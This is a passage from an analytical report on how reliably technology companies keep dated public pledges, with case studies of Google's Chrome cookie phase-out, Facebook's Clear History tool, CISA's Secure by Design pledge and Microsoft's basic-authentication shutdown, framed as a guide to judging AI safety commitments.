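# How often technology companies keep dated public pledges, and what that implies for AI safety commitments

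## What a dated pledge is and how its outcome is scored

A dated pledge is a company's public promise to do a stated thing by a stated date or within a stated period. Large technology companies have made such promises about privacy, security and the content they allow on their platforms. Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI systems have made similar promises about safety. Some of the AI promises have no date and take effect only if something happens, for instance if a model proves capable of a named kind of harm. These conditional commitments need separate treatment.

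People outside a company can't know in advance whether it will keep a promise, but they can look at how earlier promises turned out. This requires a definition of a promise, a fixed way of scoring outcomes, and a list that includes the promises companies kept. The best-known lists of technology companies' promises leave out the kept ones, which limits what anyone can conclude from them.

### Pledges, aspirations, launch dates and legal duties

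Political scientists have dealt with the same problem in election promises, and their test also works well for company pledges. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) covers 18,743 pledges in 12 countries. It counts a statement as a pledge only if it commits the party to a specific action or outcome that researchers can later check. Testability matters more than firm wording. "We support" can introduce a pledge if something testable follows, but a vow to "ensure that our government shows respect for families" is rhetoric because it names nothing testable.

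People applying the test can still disagree. When nine researchers separately identified the pledges in part of one Canadian manifesto, pairs of them agreed 74 percent of the time on average. In a second exercise, pairs agreed 93 percent of the time on whether 40 pledges had been fully, partly or not fulfilled. The two figures come from different formulas, and everyone in the second exercise worked from the same file of evidence, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Still, it suggests that much of the difficulty is in deciding what someone promised.

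A dated pledge must pass that test and also give a date or a period. Many corporate statements do neither. In 2018 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told a Senate committee that the company was "investing heavily in people and technology" to keep its community safe. She named no amount and no end date, so her statement is an aspiration, and no later event could settle whether Facebook met it. *Big Tech's Broken Promises*, an online tracker run by the American advocacy group Issue One, nonetheless lists it as a promise and contrasts it with the layoffs of 2023.

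Product launch dates don't count as dated pledges, for another reason. A company that announces an app for the spring is predicting when it will release something it wants to sell anyway, and a delay reflects its engineering more than its good faith. A launch date does count when the product is itself a safeguard, such as a working parental control tool promised by June.

Legal duties also differ from pledges, because a law or regulator sets their terms and breaking them can bring a penalty. Issue One's tracker also includes one of these, a 2011 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission that barred Twitter from using phone numbers collected for security in its advertising. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for breaking it. A company's behavior under threat of a fine is weak evidence of how it treats a promise it can abandon without penalty. Where a company publicly promises to do more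 than the law requires, or to do it sooner, only the extra part is a pledge.

### The five outcomes

Suppose a company announces in March 2024 that by 31 December 2024 it will delete all voice recordings older than 18 months, for users in every country. The pledge can end in five ways.

| Outcome | What the invented company does |
|---|---|
| Kept on time | It finishes the deletion on 12 December 2024 and publishes confirmation. |
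| Kept late | It finishes the same deletion, in every country, on 20 May 2025. |
| Narrowed | It deletes the recordings of European users only. Or it changes "18 months" to "five years" in October and then meets the weaker promise. |
| Dropped | It announces in November 2024 that it will keep the recordings after all. |
| No outcome reported | The date passes, and it publishes nothing that shows whether it deleted anything. |

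On 1 August 2024, the pledge's status was "open" because its deadline had not arrived. It had no outcome yet, so it did not belong in any success rate.

Real cases can combine these outcomes. If the company deletes only the European recordings, and does so on 20 May 2025, the pledge is both late and narrowed. It counts as narrowed, because "kept late" requires the company to eventually do everything it promised. The 140-day delay goes into a separate column so that readers can see how common deadline slippage is, regardless of what followed. Deadline slippage means that a pledged date passes before the promised thing is done, and it can precede almost any outcome.

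A pledge is always scored against the first announced date. A company that moves its deadline from December to June and delivers everything in June has kept its pledge late, even if it announced the change well in advance. The pledge counts as open again until June, but it can no longer be scored as kept on time.

Sometimes a pledge comes due and the company doesn't say whether it kept it. Companies have good reason to mention the pledges they keep, so silence is probably a sign of failure, but it isn't proof. The on-time rate should therefore be given as a range. If a company has made 20 pledges that have come due, kept 8 on time, missed the deadline on 7 and said nothing about 5, its on-time rate is between 8 in 20 and 13 in 20, or 40 to 65 percent.

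This scheme gives no credit for effort. PolitiFact, the American fact-checking organisation, rates presidents' promises the same way. Jacobson (2025) explains in *PolitiFact kicks off the MAGA-Meter to track Donald Trump’s promises* that its ratings depend on measurable results, and that a president who merely tries does not earn even the middle rating of "Compromise".

### Counting pledges or counting deadlines

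Suppose a company promises something for 2022, postpones it to 2023, then to 2024, then to 2025, and delivers that year. This counts as one promise kept late if outcomes are scored by pledge, or as three misses and one success if they are scored by deadline.

Counting by pledge and counting by deadline can give a company different records. Suppose a company missed three of the four deadlines it set for one pledge, and kept nine other pledges by their only deadlines. By pledge, it failed to deliver on time once in ten, or 10 percent. By deadline, it missed three of thirteen, or 23 percent. Both figures are correct. The first helps in judging whether a new promise will be kept by its first date, and the second in judging how much to trust whatever date the company is currently giving. The difference matters in practice for cases like Google's, which set successive dates for removing third-party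 cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites, from its Chrome browser. Counting by pledge is the better default for judging a new promise, because otherwise one much-postponed project can dominate a company's record.

Issue One's tracker has no fixed unit of counting, so one rule or one finding can produce several entries. Four entries cover a single X (formerly Twitter) rule on false information about elections. They give two different dates for the rule, and two of them appear to describe the same network of accounts. A single US Justice Department finding about Russian-funded videos also appears as four broken promises, one each for X, TikTok, Meta and YouTube.

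### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that ended a given way, used as the starting estimate for a new case. Those past cases are called the reference class. If large companies kept 12 of 40 past privacy pledges on time, the base rate is 30 percent, and an estimate for the next such pledge should start there, before anyone studies its details.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what is known about how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely on the first kind of information even when it is limited and the second kind is available. One result is what they called the planning fallacy, in which writers, scientists and engineers underestimate how long their projects will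 take despite long experience of running late. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but the error also appears where underestimates are penalized.

Plans run late partly because each possible mishap looks unlikely on its own, while the chance that at least one occurs can be much higher. If a plan faces ten independent mishaps, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a delay, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance of running late. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding some slack to the schedule rarely helps enough because the new estimate stays too close to the old one. They recommended asking how long such projects usually take. Kahneman later wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that they came to call this the outside view, and reasoning from the plan itself the inside view.

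The standard example comes from Kahneman's own experience. It appears in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the passage. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. He asked everyone to write down how many months the team needed to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He added that the present team was, if anything, slightly below average. The group carried on and finished about eight years later. The expert had known this history but had not connected it with the team's own schedule.

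Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky use the example of predicting a book's sales. A forecaster could look at all hardcover novels, which provide plenty of data but vary widely, or at the same author's earlier books, which are more similar but few. The same trade-off applies to an AI company's promise to install a safeguard by a given month, which could be grouped with that company's earlier promises, with other firms' security pledges, or with every dated pledge in the industry. Forecasters should choose the class before seeing the result for each one, because otherwise they can get almost any number.

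Changing the quantity being predicted sometimes makes different cases easier to compare. The costs of development projects in different technologies are hard to compare, but the percentage by which each project overruns its budget is easier to compare because it reflects how realistic the planning was. Likewise, an AI safeguard has little in common with a browser setting, but one can compare how far each ran past its first announced date. Kahneman and Tversky suggested their procedure as better practice and had not tested it systematically. An estimate that combines a base rate with the particulars of a case can only be as good as the list of cases behind the base rate.

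### What the existing compilations can support

Issue One launched its tracker in August 2024 with what it described as more than 100 broken promises and last updated it in October 2025. The tracker is one of three compilations that people are likely to cite, and it is useful for finding cases because each entry links to sources. Some entries record plain reversals. For example, Twitter signed the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation in June 2022 and left it in May 2023.

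Very few entries resemble dated pledges, though. Most pair a standing rule, such as a ban on hate groups, with a later report that some of the banned material was still there. That shows imperfect enforcement, not a missed deadline. Issue One's guide to the data explains that the "broken" date can even come before the promise, when a company said something that existing evidence already contradicted. Such a statement is misleading, and possibly a worse offence than a missed deadline, but it doesn't show whether companies deliver what they schedule. One of the rare entries with exact dates concerns Meta's promise to accept no new political ads in the United States from 29 October to 5 November 2024. The complaint is that ads uploaded just before the cut-off could still run, which the promise as worded allowed.

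Accountable Tech, another American advocacy group, circulated a much shorter document, *The need for increased scrutiny ahead of Senate's first AI Insight Forum* (2023). It presents six cases, five about Google or Facebook and one about OpenAI's failure to enforce its limits on political uses of ChatGPT. The group released it alongside an advertising campaign on Capitol Hill to persuade senators not to rely on voluntary AI commitments, and chose cases that supported this argument. The cases also need to be checked against exactly what each company promised. For example, YouTube had agreed to stop showing personalised ads on children's videos. Google later said that ads for adults on such videos were useful. Accountable Tech treats this as a direct contradiction, but an ad can be meant for adults without being personalised.

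The third compilation, *All Change, No Fix* (2021), counts policy changes rather than promises. Frank Bass, Viviana Padelli and Bergen Smith of Decode Democracy, a campaign within the nonprofit MapLight, found at least 321 changes at nine platforms between August 2019 and January 2021. That is about 18 a month, and 70 percent of them came from Google, Facebook and Twitter. The total includes both tightened and loosened rules. Facebook, for example, banned ads for hand sanitiser in March 2020 and lifted the ban in August. The total also includes notable instances of enforcing an existing rule. The count is good evidence that platform rules were unstable in those months, but it doesn't show how many promises the companies kept.

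None of this yields a failure rate, because Issue One included a promise in its tracker only if the company later withdrew it, changed it, sidelined it or never fulfilled it. A hundred broken promises would be 80 percent of the total if companies had kept 25 others, but 10 percent if they had kept 900, and the tracker doesn't record how many they kept.

A denominator borrowed from another source does not produce a valid rate. Dividing Issue One's 100 by Decode Democracy's 321 gives 31 percent, but every case in a rate's numerator must also appear in its denominator. Issue One's figure covers promises made between 2006 and 2025, while Decode Democracy's covers policy changes from less than 18 months. The units also differ, because Decode Democracy counted a change across all of one company's platforms once, whereas Issue One could enter a single rule four times.

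Counting kept pledges as well as broken ones can overturn an impression based on failures. In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. Thomson and colleagues scored both kept and broken pledges and found that governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59 percent of theirs, or 5,044 of 8,547. That figure combines pledges kept in full with pledges that would count as narrowed in this report. It also depends on the mix of pledges. Parties fulfilled 89 percent of their pledges to leave something as it was, and without those the rate falls to 56 percent. None of these percentages transfers to technology companies, which face no voters and need no coalition partners.

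The method used to track political promises can also be applied to technology companies' pledges. PolitiFact listed 75 of Donald Trump's promises in January 2025, before his second term began, so no promise could be chosen because it had failed. Researchers can do the same for technology companies by collecting every dated pledge from the companies' own announcements over a fixed period, and recording each pledge's first deadline and exact wording before looking up what happened.

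## Privacy pledges and their outcomes

In January 2020 Google promised to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser within two years. It postponed the removal three times and cancelled it in 2024. In 2025 it also cancelled the weaker measure it had offered as a replacement. The case is unusually well documented because a British regulator supervised the project and published regular reports on it. Google also made smaller dated promises as part of the project, and it met one of them on the exact date.

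### What third-party cookies do

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website gives to a visitor's browser. The browser stores it and sends it back on the next visit, which lets the site recognize the visitor. First-party cookies come from the site itself, while third-party cookies come from another company whose material, such as an ad, an image or a social media button, appears on the page.

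Suppose a news site and a shoe shop use the same advertising company. When a reader opens the news site, her browser fetches an ad from the company's server, which also sets a cookie containing an identification number. When she opens the shoe shop's site an hour later, her browser contacts the same server and sends the number back. The company now knows that one browser visited both sites, and it can show her shoe ads the next time she reads the news. If thousands of sites use the company, it can assemble a long record of what she reads and buys.

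The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), began supervising the project. In its decision closing the case, the CMA (2025) called these cookies the main way for publishers and advertising firms to recognize the same person on different sites. Chrome accounted for around half or more of all page views, so removing the cookies from Chrome would have changed the whole online advertising business.

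Other browsers had less trouble blocking third-party cookies. According to SC Media, Mozilla's Firefox began doing so by default for all users in September 2019, and Apple's Safari followed in March 2020. Google argued that this approach was too blunt. In the Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020), Justin Schuh, then Chrome's director of engineering, warned that it would hurt websites that depend on advertising and push advertisers towards fingerprinting. Fingerprinting recognizes a device by its particular combination of characteristics, and users have even less control over it than over cookies. Google planned to build replacements first, under the name Privacy Sandbox, and then remove the cookies.

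One of these replacements is Topics. As the CMA (2024) described it, Chrome sorts the sites a person visits into subjects from a public list of 469, using only each site's address. Every week it works out the person's top five subjects, without sending the browsing history anywhere. When an advertising company requests them, Chrome shares at most three subjects, drawn at random from the top fives of the last three weeks. The company might learn that someone follows football without getting a list of the pages they read.

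### "Within two years"

Schuh's promise was conditional, and Google would judge whether the conditions were met. It would phase out the cookies once the new tools met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers and it had ways to stop companies from working around the change. "Our intention is to do this within two years," he wrote, adding that Google could not do it alone.

The pledge still had a deadline, 14 January 2022, and the industry had reason to take it seriously. The CMA later found that Google's announcements had created the expectation that it was determined to remove the cookies within two years.

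Google first postponed its phase-out of third-party cookies in Chrome on 24 June 2021. Goel (2021), in *An updated timeline for Privacy Sandbox milestones*, wrote that "more time is needed across the ecosystem to get this right." Google said it wanted time for public discussion, talks with regulators, and publishers and advertisers to move to the new tools. The new schedule gave the industry nine months to switch, starting in late 2022, followed by a three-month phase-out ending in late 2023. At the time of the postponement, seventeen months into the original two years, Chrome and others had made more than 30 proposals for new tools, four of which were in public trials.

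Fortune (2024) reported that Google dropped one of those four, FLoC, at the start of 2022 and replaced it with Topics. FLoC was an early tool for targeting ads by interest, and digital rights campaigners said it would worsen discrimination and predatory advertising.

In July 2022 Google moved the date again. Its main reason, given in *Expanding testing for the Privacy Sandbox for the Web* (2022), was that companies trying the tools had consistently asked for more time to test them. Google now intended to begin the phase-out in the second half of 2024. The earlier dates had been for finishing it, so the delay was somewhat longer than the dates alone suggest.

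Two and a half years after Google announced the project, its scheduled end was no closer. In January 2020, Google planned to complete the removal within two years. In June 2021, the planned date was about two and a half years away, and in July 2022 the removal was not due to start for at least two years. This pattern was a better guide to whether the latest date was realistic than the reasons Google gave for each delay.

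In a global survey by the research firm Forrester at the end of 2022, 51 percent of marketers did not believe that Google would ever remove third-party cookies.

### The regulator's role

The CMA opened its investigation on 7 January 2021, a year after the promise. It worried that a privacy measure could also help Google against its competitors, because Google sells advertising as well as making the browser. Without third-party cookies, rival advertising firms would lose their main way of following people between sites, while Google would still have the data it collected through its own services. The replacement tools would also be part of Chrome, so Google could design them to favor its own advertising business, and outsiders would find that hard to check. The CMA also worried that Chrome users would get little real choice over how advertisers used their data.

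Google offered commitments to settle the case, and the CMA accepted a strengthened version on 11 February 2022. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, this ended the investigation without a decision on whether Google had broken the law. Google had to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator in designing the tools, avoid favoring its own advertising business, and limit its use of personal data once the cookies were gone. A bank, ING, monitored parts of the agreement. Google also had to wait at least 60 days before removing any cookies, and this standstill period could be extended to 120 days.

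These commitments were legally binding, but they only governed how Google could remove the cookies and did not require it to do so. In April 2024 the CMA found that Google was complying with the commitments, in the same report that announced another delay to the removal. Google could therefore meet its legal duties in full and still abandon the public promise that had led to them.

### The 1 percent test

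On 14 December 2023, Google announced its first real step toward phasing out third-party cookies. From 4 January 2024, Chrome would block them by default for 1 percent of its users, chosen at random (Chavez, 2023, *The next step toward phasing out third-party cookies in Chrome*). If a site stopped working, a user could temporarily turn the cookies back on for it. Google planned to extend the block to everyone else in the second half of 2024, as long as it could settle the CMA's remaining concerns.

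Google began the limited test on schedule. Its *Third-party cookies restricted by default for 1% of Chrome users* (2024) confirmed that the blocking started on 4 January and would take several days to reach the full 1 percent. Forrester estimated that it affected about 30 million people. Forrester's post of the same day, *Google Makes Good On Its Resolution To Deprecate Third-Party Cookies In 2024* (2024), turned out to be premature. Google had kept a promise made three weeks earlier to run the test, but it had not yet fulfilled its 2020 promise for the other 99 percent of users.

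The test was meant to show what advertising would look like without the cookies. Google labeled roughly a tenth of Chrome traffic so that companies could compare groups of users:

| Share of Chrome traffic | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Used | Not used for targeting |
| 7.5% | Available, but testers agreed not to use them | Used |
| 0.75% | Blocked | Available |
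| 0.25% | Blocked | Blocked |

The two smaller groups made up the 1 percent whose cookies Google blocked. They gave a cleaner comparison than the 7.5 percent group, where companies outside the test could still bid for ads using cookies. But some companies would have struggled to collect enough data from such small groups.

According to the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025), publishers earned around 30 percent less from each ad shown without third-party cookies, even with Google's replacement tools in place. Google's own search advertising suffered less, but YouTube's losses were within the range seen among independent advertising firms.

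The 30 percent figure probably overstates the long-run loss, because few companies took part, many participants expected better results once everyone used the tools, and Google was still improving them. But the figure does show that in the first half of 2024 the tools were far from meeting Schuh's condition that they satisfy publishers and advertisers.

### Cancellation

Google postponed the phase-out for a third time on 23 April 2024. *Update on the plan for phase-out of third-party cookies on Chrome* (2024) cited conflicting feedback from the industry, regulators and developers, and the CMA's need for time to review the test results, which were due by the end of June. Google now hoped to start the phase-out in early 2025. The CMA described this as a "limited delay" that it had agreed with Google.

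The CMA still had concerns to resolve. Retail TouchPoints' *Google Again Delays Cookie Deprecation, This Time to 2025* (2024) reported that the regulator had raised 39 that January. They included the risk that the tools might strengthen Google Ad Manager, which already served more than 90 percent of display ads in the UK, and the unsettled question of who would control the tools in the long run.

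The 2024 date had also been very tight. If Google had started the standstill on 1 July, the day after the test results were due, a full 120 days would have lasted until 29 October. That would have left about two months for a phase-out that Google had earlier expected to take three, and the CMA would have had no time to study the results before the standstill began.

Three months later, Google dropped its deadline for removing third-party cookies. On 22 July 2024, Chavez (2024) announced in *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* that Chrome would keep them and ask users to choose whether to allow them. He said that early tests were promising but that the transition would take a lot of work and affect everyone involved in online advertising. He gave no date for the new prompt, and Google (2024) described its overall timeline as pending in a later report to the CMA. The Electronic Frontier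 Foundation, a digital rights group, had just published advice on avoiding Privacy Sandbox tracking, which it updated the same day to say that Google had "backtracked on its privacy promise" (EFF, 2024).

Google never released the prompt either. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) announced on 22 April 2025 that Google had dropped it. He again mentioned divided opinion in the industry, and added that privacy technology, AI and regulation had all changed since the project began. Users could still block the cookies in Chrome's settings. Chrome's private browsing mode, Incognito, would continue to block them by default, but it accounted for less than 10 percent of browsing on Android and Windows devices in the UK and the European Economic Area.

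In the same announcement, Google made a new dated pledge, saying it planned to launch IP Protection in Incognito mode in the third quarter of 2025. The feature would hide a user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, from companies that could use it for tracking. Google did not launch it that quarter. On 17 October, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) listed IP Protection among the technologies Google was retiring.

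Google also dropped Topics and the main tools for targeting ads and measuring their results. It kept a few others, including one that makes it easier to log in to a site with an existing account. Chavez blamed low adoption, and the CMA cited research in which fewer than 20 percent of sites had adopted one of the main advertising tools. But Google's own decisions must have contributed to the low adoption, because advertising firms had little reason to switch while the old cookies worked better and Google had said they were staying.

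The CMA released Google from its commitments the same day. All fifteen companies and groups that responded to its consultation had objected, many worried that Google could change its mind again. The CMA replied that the legal test was whether its concerns existed now, and that it could look at the matter afresh if Google returned to the plan.

### Was the regulator to blame?

The CMA may have stopped Google from keeping its promise, but the evidence does not prove it. Google announced the first postponement 13 days after the CMA began consulting on the commitments, and agreed on the third with the CMA. Firefox and Safari had blocked the same cookies without a similar process.

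But the CMA never forbade the removal. In April 2024 it wrote that its concerns did not rule out the changes, and it was up to Google when to start the standstill. The second postponement came mainly because companies wanted more time for testing. The test results also gave Google a commercial reason to stop, since publishers and YouTube both stood to lose money. The regulator was involved only because Google owned both a dominant browser and a large advertising business. That was already true in January 2020, so a realistic schedule would have allowed for the regulator's involvement.

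Google's pledge to remove the cookies counts as dropped, even though it was conditional. Google had promised to remove them only once the replacements worked, and in the tests they didn't work well enough. This is Google's best defense, and a fair one against a charge of bad faith. Google announced the cancellation 920 days after the first deadline. If each deadline is counted separately, Google set four and met none, although it withdrew each one before it arrived.

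### Facebook's Clear History

Facebook's pledge to build a Clear History tool turned out better. Facebook announced the tool in May 2018, weeks after the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. Facebook collects information about what people do elsewhere online, partly through Pixel, tracking code that other businesses put on their sites. Egan (2018), in *Getting Feedback on New Tools to Protect People’s Privacy*, promised a feature that would show people which sites and apps had sent Facebook information about them. Consumer Reports quoted the rest of the promise, which was that people could delete this information from their accounts and stop Facebook from storing it with their accounts in the future, and that the tool would take "a few months" to build.

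Facebook had promised the tool within "a few months" but released it worldwide on 28 January 2020, about 21 months after announcing it, under the new name Off-Facebook Activity. If "a few months" means six at most, the delay was around 15 months. Facebook explained that it did not keep each person's information in one central profile, so its engineers had to combine many sources of data and extensively redesign the systems that stored them. Silicon Republic noted that the company had also expected the tool to have some effect on its business. The engineering explanation is plausible, but it suggests that Facebook promised the tool before working out how to build it.

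It is less clear whether Facebook delivered everything it promised. The finished tool "disconnects" information from a person's account, which is not the same as erasing it. An article in Fortune (2020) called the tool virtually ineffective and said Facebook had implied that people could opt out of having the data collected at all. The name Clear History gave that impression, but Egan promised only to let people delete information "from your account" and to stop Facebook from storing it in connection with the account. Disconnecting the data does both, so the pledge counts as kept late, though anyone who thinks "delete" should mean erase would call it narrowed.

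Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the worldwide release on Data Privacy Day. *Starting the Decade by Giving You More Control Over Your Privacy* (Zuckerberg, 2020) presented it as part of a goal to build much stronger privacy protections over the next decade. Because that goal is an aspiration, nobody will be able to judge in 2030 whether it was met.

### The scores

| Pledge | Announced | First deadline | What happened | Delay | Outcome |
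|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: Clear History | May 2018 | "A few months", taken as November 2018 | Released worldwide on 28 January 2020 | About 15 months | Kept late (arguably narrowed) |
| Google: remove third-party cookies from Chrome | 14 January 2020 | 14 January 2022 | Cancelled on 22 July 2024 | Never delivered | Dropped |
| Google: start blocking the cookies for 1% of users | 14 December 2023 | 4 January 2024 | Started on 4 January 2024 | None | Kept on time |
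| Google: IP Protection in Incognito mode | 22 April 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Retired on 17 October 2025 | Never delivered | Dropped |

Google's cookie prompt isn't in the table because it never had a date.

Only one of the four pledges was kept on time, but these pledges were not selected in a way that gives a base rate for privacy pledges. The table includes the cookie phase-out because it is famous, and it is famous largely because it failed. The two smaller Google pledges were part of the same project, which is why they are included, so three of the four rows depend on one company and one set of decisions. The pledge that Google kept was also the easiest, since Google announced the test only three weeks ahead, when most of the work must already have been done.

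The table also leaves out several well-known privacy promises, including Meta's plan to encrypt Messenger conversations by default, Google's 2022 promise to delete location records of visits to abortion clinics, Apple's promises about app tracking and about its online checks of developers' certificates, and Microsoft's plan to keep European customers' data in Europe. Apple's tracking prompt and Messenger's default encryption eventually reached users, so a fuller table would probably show more pledges kept late and a smaller share dropped.

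## Security pledges and their outcomes

In May 2024, 68 software companies signed a public pledge to work on making their products more secure over the following year. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the pledge, and hundreds more companies signed it later. At least six of the first 68 had published a progress report by about the end of their year. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many of the others kept the pledge, in large part because of its wording.

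Other security deadlines are easier to check. Microsoft promised to switch off an insecure way of logging in to its email service by October 2020 and finished more than two years late. When a Google research team finds a flaw in a company's software, it gives the company 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Companies do better with these deadlines, although fixing one flaw is a much smaller job.

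### What the signers promised

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* covers software for businesses and other organizations, including cloud services, but not consumer products. It has seven goals:

- increase customers' use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- reduce default passwords, which are the same on every copy of a product
- reduce at least one whole class of flaw, such as those that let attackers slip commands into a database
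- get more customers to install security patches
- publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which allows members of the public to look for flaws and promises not to sue those who do so in good faith
- publish accurate and timely records of flaws in CVE, the shared public catalogue
- make it easier for customers to find evidence of break-ins, for example by giving them activity logs

Each company had a year from the day it signed. The first 68 signed on 8 May 2024, so their deadline was 8 May 2025. A company that joined in October 2024 had until October 2025.

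The pledge commits signers only to "a good-faith effort to work towards the goals", although CISA described those goals in firm terms at the launch. For example, a company would "demonstrate actions taken to measurably increase" the use of multi-factor authentication within a year of signing. Companies that make measurable progress should publish an account of it within the year, but CISA only encourages those that make none to explain what they tried and what got in the way. A signer that tried but made no progress could therefore keep the pledge without publishing anything.

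Companies also choose how to measure their own progress. For multi-factor authentication, a signer can publish the percentage of users who have it, or write a blog post about a product that now turns it on by default. It can start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. An increase from 10 to 11 percent of users would be measurable progress. The disclosure policy is much easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a company has published one and what it allows.

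CISA originally wanted firmer commitments. According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry executives pushed back, and companies worried that the agency was in effect trying to regulate software security. The softer wording probably made the pledge easier to sign. The number of signers rose from 68 to 248 in less than six months, and Easterly, then CISA's director, put it at more than 250 in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*. By July 2026 it had reached 367, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), by the security firm Bright Defense.

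### How many companies reported

Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the program, estimated that there had been "maybe 15 or so reports" showing measurable progress by October 2024, nearly halfway through the first year. In an interview for The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, he said the results had exceeded expectations and gave examples such as Fortinet's new requirement that customers receive automatic security updates.

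In June 2025, a month after the first signers' year ended, CISA's public list, *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, linked to material from ten companies. Only five of them were among the first 68 signers: Amazon Web Services, Chainguard, Cloudflare, Fortinet and Microsoft. The list omitted an update that Sophos, another of the first signers, had published within the year. ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge* covered that update.

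That makes at least six of the first 68 companies, or 9 percent. If Cable's 15 reports all came from different companies in that group, the share would be 22 percent. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* at one point named 267 companies, but most had joined after June 2024 and their pledges were still open in June 2025, so 267 is the wrong denominator.

Some of the reports contain little evidence of results. One of CISA's two links for the data security company Rubrik goes to a post with a title about Rubrik adopting the pledge. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security work for 11 months, which is a measure of effort. Sophos was more candid and said in July 2025 that it had made progress on the seven goals but had not fully achieved all of them, as Bright Defense noted.

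CISA did not plan to penalize companies that published nothing, or even to remove them from the list of signers. Cable argued that they should stay on the list so that customers could see who had not followed through. CISA was building a web page of progress reports, and he expected it to make missing reports obvious.

The page was a poor way to identify these companies. It listed only companies that had reported, so a customer had to compare it with the separate list of signers, which gave no signing dates. CISA had also missed Sophos's report, so a company absent from the page might still have published one. CISA states on the page that it neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies follow it.

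Cable said that CISA wanted an independent civil-society group to assess progress, because the agency should not both organize the pledge and judge who had met it. No independent assessment seems to have followed. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration. The other two senior advisers behind the program, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their resignations in April 2025, weeks before the first deadline (Nextgov, *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*, 2025). In October 2026, CISA was still recovering from major staff cuts (Geller, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, 2026). A month later, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) announced a nonprofit that plans to measure the state of software security. Its measurements could eventually supply some of the missing evidence.

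### Microsoft and basic authentication

Microsoft's plan to end basic authentication is easier to score, because at any moment the old login method either works or doesn't. With basic authentication, an email app sends the user's name and password to the server with every request, and often stores them on the device. Attackers who steal the password can try it elsewhere, and multi-factor authentication is hard to add. The replacement, OAuth, gives the app a token that expires and works only for the app and service it was made for.

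Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted email service for organizations. Microsoft's *Improving Security* (2019) announced that the service would stop accepting basic authentication on 13 October 2020 for four of the ways in which apps connect to it. Microsoft had already set the same date for a fifth in 2018. It then changed the plan several times:

| Announced | New date for ending basic authentication |
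|---|---|
| 20 September 2019 | 13 October 2020 |
| 3 April 2020 | Second half of 2021, for organizations still using it |
| February 2021 | None ("until further notice") |
| 23 September 2021 | Starting on 1 October 2022 |
| 1 September 2022 | First week of January 2023, for organizations that asked for more time |

Microsoft's *Basic Authentication and Exchange Online* (2020) attributed the first delay, early in the pandemic, to COVID-19. During the delays, Microsoft still turned off basic authentication for organizations that were not using it, which numbered in the millions by its own count. It also planned to turn it off temporarily for some of the remaining organizations, for 12 to 48 hours during 2022, to show them which of their apps would stop working.

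In *Basic Authentication and Exchange Online* (2021), Microsoft ruled out any use of basic authentication after October 2022, with one exception for sending mail. Many customers were still not ready a month before that date, when Microsoft said in *Basic Authentication Deprecation in Exchange Online* (2022) that some had not heard about the change and others had not done the work. Microsoft let customers turn basic authentication back on until the end of December.

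Microsoft's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online* confirms that the company finished the shut-off in early 2023. That was about 27 months after the first deadline, so the pledge counts as kept late. By then the shut-off covered more types of connection than Microsoft had promised in 2019. If each deadline is counted separately, Microsoft missed three and met the fourth.

The exception was SMTP AUTH, which printers, scanners and other devices use to send email. Microsoft had left it out of the 2019 pledge because so many devices depended on it, so keeping it available didn't break that pledge. In April 2024, Microsoft's *Exchange Online to retire Basic auth for Client Submission (SMTP AUTH)* (2024) set a deadline of September 2025 and told customers not to ask support staff for exceptions because there would be none.

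Microsoft later moved the shut-off to March and April 2026, and in January 2026 it postponed the shut-off again. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* (2026) describes the new plan. Microsoft will turn the old login off at the end of December 2026, but administrators will be able to turn it back on. In the second half of 2027, Microsoft will announce a date for permanent removal, which will therefore come at least 21 months after the first deadline.

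Microsoft's *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026) attributes the new timeline to customers' difficulty modernizing old email systems. This is believable. Only a printer's manufacturer can update its software, and Office 365 for IT Pros reports hearing that many manufacturers have no answer when customers ask about it. But Microsoft knew about the devices in 2019, and it ruled out exceptions in 2021 and 2024, then made them both times. When a company insists that a date is final, that is weak evidence that it will keep to the date.

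### Google's 90-day deadline

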